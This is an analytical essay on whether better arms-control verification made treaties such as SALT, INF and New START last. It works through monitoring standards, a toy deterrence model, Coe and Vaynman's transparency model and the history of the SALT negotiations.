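# Arms-control verification and treaty survival: did better inspection make agreements last?

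## The treaties, the basic terms and the claim under test

Arms control is the practice by which states agree to limit, ban or disclose some of their weapons or military activities, usually on condition that a rival does the same. Modern arms control took shape in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first formal limits on their nuclear forces. Some agreements cap the number of weapons. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Others, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), ban a whole class of weapons, including their possession. The Treaty on Open Skies provides only for disclosure. Its members let one another fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their territory, so that each can see roughly where the others keep their forces.

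Rivals sign such agreements because each wants the other's weapons limited and accepts limits on its own in return. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020), by a former director for arms control on the US National Security Council, discusses the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A state that faces a large missile shield has to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. With both shields capped, each side could keep a force able to strike back after any attack without racing to enlarge it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave commanders more time to decide on a nuclear launch by removing missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow or a NATO capital with little or no warning.

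Arms control has more modest benefits too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalogue of treaties written for the US Congress, knowing the size and make-up of an opponent's forces makes military planning easier, and the talks were often one of the few channels open between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The catalogue also reports critics' arguments that a state should not give up forces in exchange for a promise, and that without strict enforcement only the honest party will keep the bargain. Inspection is largely meant to address that fear.

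### Terms

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what another state is doing with its weapons. Under the INF Treaty, for example, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Soviet missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant. This was a form of *on-site inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a site under agreed rules. Much monitoring needs no visit, because a state can rely on *national technical means*, which are its own satellites, radars and listening posts, used without the other side's help.

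*Verification* means using monitoring to judge whether a state is keeping a treaty's rules. Governments can still make that judgement after much of the monitoring has stopped. Russia halted New START inspections and stopped sending the required notifications during the war in Ukraine, yet the US State Department still estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded the treaty's caps, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

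*Compliance* is keeping the rules, whether or not anyone checks. The two INF parties complied with that treaty's main requirement when they destroyed about 2,600 missiles between them by May 1991. A *violation* is an act that breaks the rules, noticed or not. The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. A silo begun in 1974 would have been a violation from the first day of digging, even if a satellite didn't photograph it until weeks later.

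A party's duties can also stop without any violation. *Expiry* means a treaty ends on a date fixed in advance, as New START did on 5 February 2026. *Withdrawal* means a party leaves early. Arms-control treaties commonly contain a *withdrawal clause*, an article that lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice, and the United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002. *Suspension* is less clear-cut, because a party stops carrying out some or all of its duties without leaving the treaty, as Russia did with New START in February 2023.

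So a state can break a treaty and stay in it for years, and it can leave a treaty that it has never broken. Wolfsthal thinks the difference matters a good deal in practice. The American exit from the ABM Treaty at least gave Russia warning, he writes, whereas much of the distrust that has grown in the United States comes from Russia's apparent readiness to violate agreements covertly when it could have left them openly. (Moscow denied the main charge, which concerned the INF Treaty.)

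### The agreements

The table covers six regimes, with the SALT agreements on separate lines. One entry involves *safeguards*, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

| Agreement | What it limits, bans or opens | Took effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | Froze US and Soviet land-based and submarine missile launchers | October 1972 | Five-year term ended October 1977 |
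| SALT I: ABM Treaty | Capped missile-defence sites and interceptors | October 1972 | Ended June 2002 |
| SALT II | Equal ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400, then 2,250 | Never (signed June 1979) | Never in force |
| INF Treaty | Banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | June 1988 | Ended 2 August 2019 |
| New START | Capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side, with limits on missiles and bombers | February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 |
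| Open Skies | Opens members' territory to unarmed observation flights | January 2002 | In force without the United States (left November 2020) and Russia (left December 2021) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Bars the spread of nuclear weapons; members without them accept safeguards | March 1970 | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| CWC | Bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons | April 1997 | In force |

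Every agreement in the table that bound only Washington and Moscow has ended. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, the two have no formal arms-control treaty between them for the first time since the 1970s. A few older agreements survive, such as one of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but they deal with accidents and misreadings and don't limit the size of either arsenal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast released two days after New START expired, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant, however, found no tacit understanding, and a six-month deal would in any case have run out in August.

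Nothing has replaced the lost limits. The Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points, and the last commits the three countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration sets no limit on any weapon and no date.

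The multilateral treaties are in better legal shape, though the NPT is under strain. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November. Iran was still a party at the start of December, but the IAEA had not had access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Tehran, bases its case on that lack of access.

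### What it means for a treaty to last

The dates in the table measure legal survival, the period in which a treaty binds its parties. This is the easiest sense of "lasting" to date, but on its own it can make a treaty look more or less durable than it was.

Whether states comply with a treaty is separate from whether it is in force. When the SALT I Interim Agreement reached the end of its five-year term in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it until they had finished SALT II. The INF Treaty, by the American account, stayed in force after Russia had stopped complying. Washington accused Russia of violating it during President Obama's second term, and the treaty lasted until 2019. Russia complied only partly with New START in the treaty's last three years, refusing the required inspections but, as far as the State Department could tell, roughly keeping to the numerical limits.

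A treaty has an effect if it changes what its parties would otherwise have done. A state can obey a rule perfectly without changing its plans. The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to make significant changes in its planned nuclear forces, and some critics of SALT II complained at the time that its ceilings matched what the two sides had already deployed. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on cuts that President George W. Bush had meant to make anyway; he put them into a treaty only because Russia insisted. SALT I shows another way that states can obey a treaty without much effect. It froze launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, so both sides could respect the freeze while the number of deliverable warheads grew enormously.

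The INF Treaty looks stronger on this score, since both governments destroyed missiles that they regarded as modern and effective. Even so, effect is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe the same decades without the treaty. This also makes inspection harder to judge, since a long record of compliance may result from good inspection or only from a treaty that demanded little.

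### The claim and its four conditions

The claim under test is short. If cheating is always seen, no one cheats, and so the treaty keeps itself.

The reasoning behind this claim is sensible. No court or police force can make the United States or Russia keep its word, so an arms treaty between them has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest. The main threat to such an agreement is secret cheating, especially cheating that prepares a *breakout*, a fast move beyond the limits to gain an advantage before others can respond. Without secrecy, the cheater loses its head start. A government that expects the other side to notice at once and react has nothing to gain by cheating, and its rival, knowing this, has no need to arm as a precaution or leave the treaty. On this argument, the trouble with past treaties was poor monitoring, and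 AI systems that can sift every satellite image and sensor record could fix that.

For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

1. Violations are detected.
2. Detection brings a response that hurts.
3. States go on letting themselves be watched.
4. Each party still prefers the treaty to being without it.

Better sensors and analysis directly affect only detection. The relevant measure is the *detection probability*, the chance that someone notices a given violation within a given time. The time matters as much as the chance, because learning of a hidden missile force after its deployment is of little use. The required probability can be calculated from what the cheater stands to gain and lose.

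Somebody has to decide to impose the loss. Tim Morrison, a national security official in the first Trump administration, told senators in February 2026 that "the only means to reliably enforce compliance" is the ability to threaten a compelling response, CBS News reported. Wolfsthal sets a lower standard. In his view, good agreements have verification designed on the assumption that the partner will break its word, and the watching side needs to find out in time to protect itself. He judges that American verification met this standard because it helped to deny Russia a clear military advantage from its violations. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that better inspection made agreements last. By Wolfsthal's own account, the United States detected the violations but verification did not prevent them, and the INF Treaty had ended some months before he published.

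A state can accept a limit on its weapons but refuse the inspections meant to verify it. In the second half of 2020 the Trump administration offered to extend New START by one year if Russia would freeze its total number of warheads for the same period. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia agreed to the freeze in principle but refused the verification regime that the Americans wanted with it, and the two sides had no agreement when the administration left office. One standing reason for such refusals is the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which inspection close enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets useful in war. More powerful monitoring may well make this problem worse, since it picks up more of what the host would like to keep secret.

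The claim does little to explain whether each party still wants the treaty, because it treats cheating as the only thing that can go wrong. Withdrawal and expiry happen openly, so even perfect detection would add nothing. A party may want to leave after a *power shift*, a change in relative strength that makes its old bargain worth less, or more, than it was. New START did not bind China, whose stockpile the Pentagon put at about 200 nuclear weapons in 2019 and expects to pass 1,000 by 2035. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that Washington should accept. Morrison and Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, disagreed, arguing that the treaty left several pressing concerns unaddressed. As CBS News describes the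 hearing, the dispute was over the value of limits that did not cover China. It took place within weeks of the State Department's estimate that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps.

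## How monitoring is supposed to keep a treaty

A government tempted to break an arms treaty has to weigh the gains against the consequences of being caught. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains how monitoring affects both. The more information a state collects about its rival's forces, the more likely it is to notice a significant violation. The rival can try to hide a violation, but it then has to build or alter facilities, and it may doubt the military value of the resulting weapons. Good monitoring therefore makes cheating harder even when the cheating goes undetected.

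Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued at the Senate's SALT II hearings in 1979 that cheating too small to be noticed would have no military significance and so would hardly be worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time for the United States to respond. Brown called this a "double bind", according to *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

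*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arming, unlike a government's resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. A state can show that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect. If the access is good enough, the other side will detect cheating immediately and respond, so neither state needs to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether one has aggressive aims. This is the strongest argument that monitoring is enough to keep a treaty, because it doesn't depend on goodwill.

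### Adequate and effective verification

American officials never required monitoring that would catch every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They spoke instead of the "adequacy" of verification and expressed it in levels of confidence, from very low to high.

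Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was *adequately verifiable* if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper from the period of that treaty, explains that verification was meant to protect the benefits of the agreement, "not to win technical, legal points". The United States therefore had to be able to detect a covert attempt to deploy strategically significant numbers of weapons, but not every departure from precise compliance.

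Timing matters because the side monitoring a treaty needs to discover cheating early enough to respond. Both arsenals were already so large that a few hidden missiles would not have changed either side's ability to retaliate. Building a hidden force large enough to do so would have taken a long time. If the other side discovered the buildup early, it could expand its own forces and cancel the advantage, and the cheater's effort would have been wasted.

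Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it did not respond. So they adopted *effective verification*, which meant that the United States should also be able to detect violations that required only a political response. Secretary of State James Baker gave an example in 1992, when he told senators that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, according to Hafemeister in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

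Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike in practice whenever officials testified in support of a treaty. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States seeing some sign of it.

The standards differ on small breaches. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms-control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reviewed six INF violations listed in a March 1993 presidential report. They included two missiles that the Soviets had left at a base and a ten-day refusal to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. He judged none of the six militarily significant and attributed most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. A government could tolerate failing to detect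 such breaches under the Nixon-to-Carter standard but not under Reagan's.

A good argument for the looser test is that a state trying to catch every violation has to watch more closely, which produces more false alarms. A demand for proof that no violation exists anywhere also can't be met, because clean evidence never rules out a hidden violation. SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter, draws on almost forty years of negotiations to argue that the only standard that can sustain a workable system is detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately.

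People disagree about which violations are militarily significant. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of SALT I, said that the Soviet violations alleged by the Reagan administration had no substantial military importance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that monitoring had not deterred them.

SIPRI gives an example in which applying the test consistently produces a politically impossible result. One proposal for a ban on producing nuclear explosive material counted verification as adequate if it could detect, over ten years, secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile. That is one per cent a year, a small change in the balance but enough material for at least 1,000 warheads a year. Brown remarked that a president who defended such a figure would quite likely make the front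 page of the *New York Times*.

### A toy case

Experts can calculate the chance of detecting some violations fairly well. They know how seismic signals weaken with distance, so they can estimate the chance that a given network of stations will detect an underground nuclear test of a given size. Judging whether that chance is high enough is harder. SIPRI notes that a cautious monitor might insist on 90 per cent, while a 30 per cent chance might deter a potential violator.

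A toy case, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a state gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats and the other side does not respond, it gains G. If it cheats and the other side does respond, it loses L. Let p be the chance that the other side detects the cheating in time, and r the chance that it responds to what it has detected. The chance of a response is then p × r, and on average cheating is worth

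(1 − pr)G − prL.

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means when

p × r ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.25.

| p (detection) | r (response) | p × r | Average value of cheating | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.198 | +0.21 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | No |

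A state that responds to every violation it detects can deter this cheating even if it misses 70 per cent of violations, but a state that responds only one time in five cannot deter it even with perfect detection. Better detection is not enough whenever the probability of a response, r, is below G/(G + L), where G is the cheater's gain if it goes unpunished and L is its loss if it is punished.

Late detection lowers L. Suppose monitors find the violation only after deployment, when a response can do much less damage, and L falls from 3 to one third. The threshold then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so a detection probability of 0.5 is no longer enough. This is why the American standards include the words "in time to respond".

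Those standards left out r, however. Woolf states that an assessment of a treaty's verifiability does not settle whether the United States can or would respond to a violation. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed it would not, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. They concluded that treaties with Moscow were a bad bargain no matter how closely the United States monitored them.

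Better monitoring might raise r as well as p, since a government finds it harder to ignore clear evidence than a rumour. But Woolf stresses that deciding whether the evidence shows a violation is a political judgement, and the history of SALT suggests that clearer evidence has only a limited effect on that judgement. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported that Soviet compliance was excellent, but the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and emphatically rejected their verdict.

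SIPRI sharply criticizes game theory as a guide to real treaties, calling the simplifications needed to solve such games "hopelessly inadequate". For instance, nobody can put a number on the political damage of being caught. The criticism is fair, and it rules out using the toy case to set a detection target for an actual treaty. But the case does show that detection and response multiply each other, so if one is weak enough, no amount of the other can make up for it.

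The formula also covers treaties that need hardly any monitoring. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary under George W. Bush, told senators that the 2002 treaty on warhead cuts needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. In the toy case, this corresponds to a G close to zero, which makes the threshold close to zero too.

### Leaving openly

A state that uses a withdrawal clause leaves openly, so the probability of detection, p, doesn't affect its decision. It compares the value of staying with the value of being outside the treaty, including whatever its rivals do once the limits have gone.

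Better monitoring can end a violation and the treaty along with it. Suppose G = 1 and L = 3 as before, and leaving openly is worth 0.3 to the state while complying is still worth 0. If p × r is only 0.1, cheating is worth 0.6, so the state stays in and cheats. If better monitoring raises p × r to 0.5, cheating is worth −1, and the state's best choice is to leave. If leaving were worth −0.5 instead, the same improvement would lead the state to stay and comply.

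Monitoring can indirectly affect how a state weighs staying in a treaty against being outside it, by reassuring the state about its rival or by exposing the state's own secrets. But much of the value of being outside comes from other things, such as the weapons the state could then build.

Brown nearly made this point at the SALT II hearings. A senator said the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered."

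### Coe and Vaynman's model

The toy case takes G, L and r as given, but in Coe and Vaynman's model the states' own choices largely determine the gains and the punishment. State A watches state B, which may arm, and the two bargain over a set of disputed issues. In each period A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then invest in arms, with some chance of success. A newly armed B would do better in a conflict, so A would have to offer it more.

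A cannot directly see B's investment in arms. It receives a signal that sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never gives a false alarm. The signal is normally better, and never worse, when B is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have shared. An arms-control deal avoids this waste by having B agree not to arm in return for more generous offers from A. If A catches B cheating, both go back to acting as they would without a deal.

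In a *closed deal*, B admits no inspectors, and A relies on satellites, spies and intercepted communications. Such a deal can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The symbols stand for the following:

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
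- S is the surplus, the total value that the two states save by having a deal.
- W is what B could get from a conflict once newly armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses.
- k is the cost of the investment.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to take away, weighted by the chance that A will do so, either because it detects the attempt or because B succeeds and the new weapons become obvious.

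As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and W − V = 3, so that the temptation is 0.22. A then needs to detect only about 16 per cent of attempts in each period if the surplus is 1, but 43 per cent if it is 0.5. The two states need less monitoring when they have more to lose from the end of the deal.

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection a treaty needs the *transparency requirement*. It rises when a state can arm quickly and when the new weapons would make a large difference. They reason that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads shift the balance more when the rival has none. Limits on warships should be easier to check from outside than limits on cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't resemble anything in civilian use.

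Where outside monitoring falls short, the states can try an *open deal*, in which B lets inspectors in or hands over information. This raises the detection probability, but because of the transparency–security trade-off, the deal must also meet a *security requirement*, which is that B must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. In the model, what A could get by exploiting the access plus what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming must not exceed the total value the two have to share.

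The transparency requirement sets a floor for openness and the security requirement sets a ceiling. An open deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling, and when the trade-off is severe it is higher. The authors compare two bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material at a small number of large, slow-working plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to enter many military bases, looking for small-scale work that a state can pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The second ban is harder to agree because its inspectors would see far more that has nothing to do with it. (Coe and Vaynman also test the trade-off on historical cases, including Iraq and the Cold War.)

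They find that a deal is always viable if monitoring reveals nothing of military use beyond whether B is complying. This holds however strong B's temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Suppose that B could arm very fast and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had begun, and the two would end up where they would have been with no deal, so A risks nothing by signing. The deal also saves both states the cost of arming and of responding. B is therefore strictly better off keeping it, which means the deal can survive some missed violations.

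Within the model, then, the claim that seeing is enough is almost right. The exception is the trade-off, which better satellites can sometimes avoid by improving outside monitoring until no inspectors are needed.

### What the model holds fixed

The result depends on the assumption that B's cost of arming, its chance of success and the detection probabilities are the same in every period. The values that the two states would get from a conflict also stay the same until B arms or opens itself to monitoring. No third country grows stronger, and no new weapon appears except the one that B might build. Both states know all of these quantities, and each knows that the other knows them. The only thing hidden from A is whether B has invested.

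If W − V in the invented example above doubles from 3 to 6, perhaps because a new technology has made the banned weapon more useful, the detection that A needs rises from 16 to 49 per cent. A treaty with 30 per cent detection would become unsound even though the inspections had not changed. In reality, A might not know that the value had changed, or might disagree with its own experts about it.

Responding to cheating is also easier in the model than in practice. A never receives a false alarm, and it punishes B whenever it detects cheating. Coe and Vaynman allow only punishments that A would want to carry out, so the assumption that A always punishes has some basis, but it still amounts to setting r at 1. They acknowledge that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, since B might then be punished for cheating it had not done.

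The model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* also covers open departure, in which B shuts out inspectors and then arms. The online appendix gives the value of this option to B. As in the toy case, it does not depend on the probability of detection. A can still prevent open departure in any viable deal by offering B enough to stay. This works because the values never change, so an offer that keeps B in the deal once will always do so.

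For the same reason, the model cannot show how long real treaties last. In the deals that Coe and Vaynman study, nobody arms or fights in any period, so a viable deal never ends. They use the model to explain why states so rarely make arms-control agreements, and they test it against negotiations that succeeded or failed. They treat the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a clear success for closed deals. Those treaties limited large warships, which rivals could easily count using spies and newspapers. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaties' collapse to later political changes in Germany and Japan, which are outside the model.

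## Watching from outside: SALT

The closest real counterpart to Coe and Vaynman's closed deal came out of the SALT negotiations, which the United States and the Soviet Union held in two rounds between 1969 and 1979. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means, and the negotiators wrote rules that each side could check with them. No foreign inspector visited a missile base under either round's agreements.

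### What they could count

American satellites could find and count Soviet missile silos because a silo is hard to hide. Builders have to dig a deep shaft, pour concrete and lay roads, which takes many months. Missile submarines were also fairly easy to count, since only a few shipyards could build them.

Missile tests revealed more. Radars tracked the missile in flight and showed how many warheads it released. Ground stations near the Soviet border recorded its *telemetry*, the radio signals that send readings such as speed and fuel use to the missile's engineers. American analysts could use these signals to estimate the missile's weight and how much it could carry.

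But nobody could see how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. During the 1970s both sides fitted missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. From orbit, a silo can look the same whether its missile has one warhead or ten. Inspectors began counting warheads on deployed missiles only in the 1990s, under a later treaty, START.

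In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* acknowledged that American intelligence had overestimated the deployment of some Soviet weapons and underestimated that of others. The committee thought that better sensors and analysis had improved the estimates since 1970.

### The freeze that failed

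Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made SALT I possible, and they compare it with a similar US proposal from 1964 that failed. The proposal would have frozen both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, but the Soviet Union refused the extensive inspections the United States wanted to check the freeze.

American officials also feared that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles might learn about American warheads and the devices meant to help them get past missile defences. They eventually decided that opening production plants to inspection would not be in the American interest. But they also judged that they could not assess Soviet compliance with the freeze without this kind of access, which neither side could safely allow.

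In the SALT negotiations the United States dropped its demand for inspections. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, "intensive research" had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Better monitoring made a deal possible. Satellites could reliably see launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes, whereas the freeze proposals had focused on missiles.

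The comparison is persuasive on that point, but it doesn't show that satellites alone made the difference. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so what had improved by 1972 was their coverage and how much officials trusted the results. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote to their online appendix. By 1972 it had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental launchers, built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, so a freeze suited it much better. Better monitoring was probably necessary for SALT I, since neither side would accept intrusive inspections, but the Soviet Union also needed a reason to want the deal.

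The American side had several aims too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses President Nixon's negotiation of the ABM Treaty to argue that policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time.

### Rules for satellites to check

Besides freezing new silos, the SALT I Interim Agreement capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, leaves verification to national technical means and bars each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or impeding it through deliberate concealment. However, the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

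Rules about the size of missiles worked less well than the limits on launchers. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the delegations could not agree on a definition of "heavy". They agreed only that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light missile as heavy. The Soviet Union then put the much larger SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11. The Senate committee concluded that this circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained. The deployment was not a clear violation, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. Better satellites would not have helped, because the agreement did not define a heavy missile.

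For SALT II, American negotiators wanted equal numbers of launchers and bombers on both sides, the start of reductions, and restraints on new technology, according to the narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). Restraints on technology are harder to check than numbers, and the negotiators relied heavily on *counting rules*, which assign a weapon to a category based on something the other side can observe, even if the category is wrong for that weapon.

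The most important counting rule dealt with MIRVs, and it worked in steps:

1. A satellite photographs the launcher that a missile will use in a test.
2. Radars and listening posts observe the test and show that the missile can release several warheads at separate targets.
3. From then on, every launcher of that type counts as a MIRV launcher, whatever missile it actually holds.

SALT II limited MIRV launchers to 1,200 on each side. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project with its agreed interpretations, also barred any missile type from carrying more warheads than it had carried in tests, which meant ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. A manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead counted towards this number even if no warhead was released. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every silo in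 two areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV silo, although some held single-warhead missiles, which meant overcounting in return for certainty.

Other provisions made the weapons easier to tell apart. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tanker aircraft of a heavy-bomber type visible differences showing that they could not carry out a bomber's mission. It also agreed to stop producing, testing and deploying the SS-16, a missile that shared its first two stages with the shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty did not limit.

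Satellites could not verify every promise. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and promised to keep to three. Soviet radars could watch for a test with more than three, but no satellite could show how many warheads a deployed Minuteman carried.

The negotiators also struggled with telemetry. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt test signals except where doing so impeded verification. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press article from the last stage of the talks, describes how a Soviet test missile could get around listening posts by recording its data on tape and dropping the tape by parachute in a capsule, leaving much less to intercept. The encryption rule was also awkward to enforce, because complaining about a missing signal might require the United States to reveal which signals it needed and could collect.

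### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments took complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that SALT I created and SALT II would have kept. American and Soviet officials met there in private to discuss ambiguous activities, exchange information and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. The Commission could neither rule that a party had broken the treaty nor impose a penalty.

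The two sides did settle some disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* begins its list of alleged Soviet breaches with unusual new silos, which appeared after the freeze on silo construction. The Soviet side explained in the Commission that they were launch-control centres, and by 1977 the American government had accepted this. After Moscow objected to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during building work, the United States made the shelters smaller.

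The Senate committee said the Commission was valuable when the United States pressed its case aggressively. It cited Soviet concealment, which had been expanding until American complaints stopped its growth. But the committee also expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all of its existing concealment.

### What happened to SALT II

The second round began in November 1972 and took almost seven years. President Carter came to office wanting lower limits than President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had agreed to at Vladivostok in 1974. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Brezhnev resisted discarding the earlier package.

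In early 1979, before SALT II was ready to sign, the CIA lost two listening posts near the Soviet border because of the Iranian revolution. The posts had followed missile tests at low altitudes, where older stations in Turkey missed some of the data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that much of the information from Iran concerned features that the treaty would limit, and he confirmed that fully replacing the posts could take up to five years. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that one senator told television interviewers in April, "The Senate is not going to buy an unverifiable treaty."

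Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June. At the Senate hearings that summer, Senator Joseph Biden predicted that verification would be "the cutting issue", according to Time's *Spies in the Sky*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments still said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he continued this policy in 1982.

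The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed the treaty, and it never made the cut to 2,250 that would have been required by the end of 1981. The two sides largely observed the other limits. The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 if it had entered into force, so the informal arrangement outlasted its planned term.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its nuclear forces on the SALT limits. He cited Soviet violations and the continuing growth of Soviet forces. That November the United States put its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service and went over the SALT II ceiling of 1,320 for MIRV launchers and such bombers combined.

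### How much of the failure was about verification

Critics of SALT II had a good technical argument about new missiles. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and it counted a missile as new if its size, weight or load changed by more than five per cent. According to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper by critics of the treaty, American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about ten per cent. Analysts had also needed more than two years to determine the SS-19's characteristics with confidence, even though they still had the Iranian posts and the Soviet Union encrypted less of its telemetry then.

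These figures are not quite as damaging as they look, because if the same error affects the measurements of an old missile and a new one, much of it cancels out when analysts compare the two. But analysts have to measure both missiles in the same way, and encryption and the loss of the posts made this less likely.

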